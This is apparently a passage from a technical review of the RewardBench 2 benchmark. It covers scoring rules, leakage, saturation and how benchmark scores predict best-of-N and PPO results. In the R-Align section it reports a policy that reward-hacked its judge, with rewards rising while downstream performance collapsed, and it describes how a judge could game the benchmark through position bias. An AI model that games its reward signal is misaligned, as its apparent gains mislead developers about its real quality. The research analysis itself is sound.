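Several papers omit the Ties domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does so because its judge compares two completions at a time, which doesn't fit the domain. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns the other 1,763 items into 5,289 pairwise comparisons, counts an item as correct only if the chosen completion wins all three of its comparisons, and averages the scores for the five remaining domains.

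Leaving out Ties can change the ranking. In the June 2025 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was seventh with 75.4, largely because it scored only 67.2 on Ties. If scores were averaged over the other five domains, it would have come first with 77.0, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 75.9.

Papers also treat equal ratings differently. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has judges rate completions from 1 to 10, as Ai2 does, but counts any tie for first place as wrong. The ratings of 8, 8, 5 and 3 that earn half a point under Ai2's rule earn nothing under this one. *Open Rubric System* (2026) records a tie, rather than a win or loss, when the chosen completion ties with at least one rejected completion and loses to none. A judge that often gives equal ratings could therefore get noticeably different scores for the same answers, depending on the rule.

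### Leakage and saturation

No one has shown that a leading model trained on RewardBench 2's items, but ruling it out would require access to the training data. Lambert could measure the contamination of the first benchmark only because Skywork's dataset was open.

Developers can also fit a judge to the benchmark without training on its items. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), which studies how to improve the instructions given to a model, starts its RewardBench 2 judge with advice to "keep the scores of correct answers close together" and save larger gaps for separating right answers from wrong ones. This advice is reasonable, but it is nearly the scoring rule for Ties, so a higher Ties score could come from knowing the rule. The data also always lists the chosen completion first, so a judge that sees the completions in their original order could score well by favoring the first.

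Overall scores on RewardBench 2 still leave room for improvement. A benchmark database at Stanford's AIMS lab, which holds responses from 188 models and other subjects, lists it as not saturated. *Beyond Rubrics* reports that the judge model Rubric-ARM-8B averaged 62.0 on the five domains, compared with 85.5 on the first RewardBench. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists an accuracy of 92.1 for "RewardBench v2", but this may not be on the same scale as Skywork's 84.1 because of differences in scoring.

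By June 2025 the best scores were already 97.6 on Focus and 96.9 on Safety, two domains that together contain half of all the items. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in Precise Instruction Following, Math and Factuality. Precise Instruction Following also has the highest share of labels that Land and Bikel flagged.

If every label the audit flagged were wrong, a perfect judge would average about 89 on the five audited domains. The actual maximum is higher because many of the flagged labels are right or defensible.

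URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 97.6 on Focus, missing only about 12 of the 495 items. It must therefore have agreed with at least 30 of the 42 Focus labels that the audit flagged. A score this high is hard to interpret, because those labels may be right, or the model may have learned to reward answers that stay close to the wording of the question even when a rejected answer is more accurate.

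## What a score predicts about best-of-N sampling and RLHF

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling and in PPO. The scores predicted best-of-N results well, but some of the highest-scoring reward models produced some of the worst policies when used in PPO.

### Best-of-N sampling

The team used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 completions for each prompt in seven downstream evaluations. These cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), programming (HumanEval+), factual questions (PopQA), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2). Each of 113 reward models scored the completions, and the team calculated the result using only the top-scoring completion for each prompt.

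Average scores on RewardBench 2 and average results on the seven evaluations had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line. Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain. Math scores predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven evaluations directly tests those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also correlated less with results on the other evaluations.

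This finding depends partly on the use of Tulu 3 8B SFT as the generator. The team also tried three stronger generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but dropped them because too many of their 16 answers were right. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, picking one at random succeeds 94% of the time, so a good reward model can hardly do better than a poor one. A weak generator tests reward models better, but the choice of reward model will probably matter less to developers who use a stronger generator on tasks it mostly gets right.

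### Training with PPO

For the second study, the team trained policies with 17 of its own reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from Ai2's Tulu preference data. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine downstream tasks. The comparison model, Tulu 3 8B DPO, was trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model and averaged 60.3.

The table shows nine of the 17 reward models. The best-of-N column averages seven evaluations and the PPO column averages nine, so the two columns are not on the same scale.

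| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
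| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the 17 reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and were trained on correctly labelled Tulu data, either alone or with Skywork data. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Two of these reward models had the same listed settings but led to policies 0.8 points apart, so much of the 1.2-point range could be noise. Malik and colleagues note that Hamish Ivison and colleagues also found in 2024 that reward models with different benchmark accuracy did about equally well in PPO.

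The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 (72.9), built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also had the best result in best-of-N sampling. But the policy trained with it gained only 0.4 points, ending at 54.5. The policy gained about as little from a reward model that had flipped training labels and scored below chance on the benchmark.

### Lineage and training prompts

Malik and colleagues attribute these poor results to two kinds of mismatch. Either the reward model and the policy come from different lineages, or the reward model's training prompts differ from those used in PPO, as when a reward model trained only on Skywork data scores answers to Tulu prompts.

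Some of the runs isolate the effects of the reward model's lineage and its training prompts. Two Tulu-based reward models trained for one epoch on Tulu data produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, while a Llama-based one trained with the same data and settings produced a policy that scored 56.4. A Tulu-based reward model trained on both datasets produced a policy that scored 60.4, compared with 58.5 for one trained with the same settings on Skywork data alone. Lineage had the larger effect. The team also repeated the runs that used Llama-based reward models, with a weaker penalty on the policy's drift, and the gap between lineages remained.

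The mismatch did no visible harm in best-of-N sampling, where the three Llama-based reward models had the three best results of the 17. One possible reason is that best-of-N sampling can only choose among completions that the original model wrote. A standard formula limits how far this moves the distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

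For best-of-N sampling with 16 completions, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most about 1.84 nats. PPO has a KL penalty but no fixed limit, so over many updates the policy can move toward text that the reward model scores too highly. Reward models also give slightly higher scores to text from their own model family, which might pull a Tulu policy toward text typical of Llama. The team tested neither explanation.

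The study also lacks the reverse experiment, in which a Llama policy would train with Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models. If the Llama-based ones did better, the mismatch would be the cause. If they did worse again, it would be more likely that these reward models are poor at guiding PPO. The study doesn't cover less closely related models either. Its Tulu and Llama models share a base model, and the team left out reward models with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) because they are complicated to combine with the policy.

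Malik and colleagues say the benchmark can guide developers' choice of a ready-made reward model for best-of-N sampling. For PPO, they advise developers to use a top model's data and training settings to train a reward model that fits their own policy, rather than download the finished model.

Following this advice avoids the loss seen with the Llama-based models, but the study gives little evidence that a better recipe leads to a better policy. Among the nine well-matched reward models, those trained on both datasets had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them were no better than the rest. Some recipes are also impossible to copy. For example, Skywork had not released the training data for the V2 model that leads the revised paper's table.

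### How much depends on a few models

Across all 17 reward models, benchmark scores and PPO results have a correlation of 0.72, but this depends heavily on the three models that the team deliberately trained on flipped labels. The correlation falls to 0.21 without the worst of them, which scored 6.1, and to −0.72 without all three.

The correlation is negative because the five mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results, not because a higher score harms a policy. Among the nine well-matched models alone, the correlation is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The benchmark did identify reward models bad enough to ruin training, but hardly any model a developer would consider scores as low as 42, the highest score among the three flipped models.

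The correlation between best-of-N results and RewardBench 2 scores depends less on the three flipped models. It is 0.92 across all 17 models and about 0.65 without those three. The 0.87 correlation for 113 reward models may also be partly due to a wide range of scores, since very bad models are easy to tell apart from good ones.

The PPO study also used only one starting policy, one algorithm and one set of prompts. For each reward model, the team reported the best intermediate version of the policy across several settings. This is how a developer would choose a model to release, but a policy that improved and then collapsed later in training would still get its peak score.

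### What the new data adds to prediction

Ai2 said that RewardBench 2 correlates more closely with results in actual use than its predecessor does. However, the two benchmarks rank the 17 reward models in much the same order, so their predictions for this group can't differ much.

Malik and colleagues also ran the 17 on two other benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and resist the influence of style. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) by Evan Frick and colleagues. One part of it uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and another uses questions with checkable answers. The published scores give these correlations for the 14 reward models without flipped labels:

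| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| First RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |

RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results better than the first RewardBench does, which supports Ai2's statement. But with the three flipped models included, the first RewardBench is slightly ahead, at 0.95 against 0.92. The other benchmarks have higher correlations than either, but 14 models are too few to rank the benchmarks. The 95% range for RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. None of the benchmarks predicts PPO results in this group, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

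PPE's checkable part also has an unfair advantage in the table because it takes questions from MATH and IFEval, two of the seven evaluations in the best-of-N study. RewardBench 2's prompts don't overlap with any of the seven, so its correlation can't come from shared questions. That is a benefit of the new data, even if it doesn't produce a higher correlation. But PPE's human-vote part didn't draw on those evaluations either, and it has the highest correlation in the table.

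### Other evidence on accuracy

Most reward model benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of comparisons a model gets right. Before RewardBench 2, researchers had already questioned how well accuracy predicts training results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used one reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, so they could measure exactly how good each policy was by that standard. They created ten more reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and used them in best-of-N sampling and PPO. Accuracy had a weak positive correlation with the policies' performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The study did not test RewardBench 2, and a stand-in reward model is simpler than real human preferences.

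For PPE, which also predates RewardBench 2, Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and let people vote on the results on a public platform. They found that, among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after training. Ai2's 14 models show the same pattern, although the PPE experiment used DPO, with preferences supplied by the reward models, rather than PPO.

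Accuracy also takes no account of how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Noam Razin and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's own completions matters too. For one prompt $x$, let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy with parameters $\theta$. In basic policy-gradient training, the size of the update that would raise the expected reward has an upper limit:

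$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\right\| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right\|^2}$$

Here the completions $y$ come from the policy. If a reward model ranks four of them perfectly but scores them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, the variance is tiny and the policy learns slowly. Because the variance depends on the policy's completions, a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another, whatever its accuracy. RewardBench 2 doesn't measure this variance, even in Ties, where the scale of a model's scores doesn't affect the result.

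*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a modified version of RewardBench 2 that leaves out Ties and splits each remaining item into three pairs, which makes scores higher than on the official scale. Two judges that write out their reasons before choosing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored almost the same, 87.9 and 88.5. Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy received a reward of 1 when the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on downstream tests. The one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, a clear case of reward hacking.

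Lai and colleagues argue that a judge can make the right choice for a bad reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge may learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair of answers and compare the judges' reasons with it. On RewardBench 2, the reasons failed this check in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

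Across the judges tested, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the policies' average results. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a choice counted as correct only if the judge's reason also passed the check. But this comparison includes only about seven judges, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the published averages give correlations of 0.66 and 0.81, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the explanations used to train two of the judges, which may partly explain why their reasons match its own. Model lineage could have contributed to the collapse too, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same series as the policy and RRM-32B does not.

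In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), Luo, Cao and colleagues compared their ranking of ten reward models with RewardBench 2's. They generated five answers to each of 1,000 rewritten prompts. For every two reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the models disagreed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2's revised table with 84.1, came last in their ranking. Skywork's older Gemma-based model, which scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2, came first. For the seven models in both rankings, the rank correlation is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

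The Skywork V2 model agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs, but this doesn't mean that it gets three-quarters of ordinary comparisons wrong, because the pairs were selected for disagreement between models. When one model is right the other is usually wrong, and the ten agreement rates average 50%. The selection may also depend on how a model's scores are distributed. Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores so that its lowest became 0 and its highest 1. One extreme score would squeeze the model's other scores together, and the selected pairs would then be mostly those on which its opponent was most confident. Still, all three Skywork V2 models finished in the bottom four, which adds to existing doubts about their benchmark scores. Luo and colleagues did not use any of the reward models for best-of-N sampling or RLHF, so their ranking has no demonstrated link to training results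 either.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of downstream test in *Personalized RewardBench*, but compared their benchmark only with other benchmarks of personal preferences, not with RewardBench 2. Their six reward models include two with known RewardBench 2 scores, Skywork's V2 models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, which scored 84.1 and 74.7. In best-of-16 sampling, the two were practically equal, at 0.187 and 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1. In PPO, the larger model did better, at 0.142 against 0.093, but its results ranged from 0.02 to 0.36 across three subject areas. The PPO runs used a very small policy and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which makes reward hacking more likely. Both tests measured whether answers suited individual users, which RewardBench 2 doesn't cover.

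Ma and colleagues conclude that their own benchmark strongly predicts downstream performance. Its rank correlations with the downstream results were 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. With only six reward models, a rank correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.
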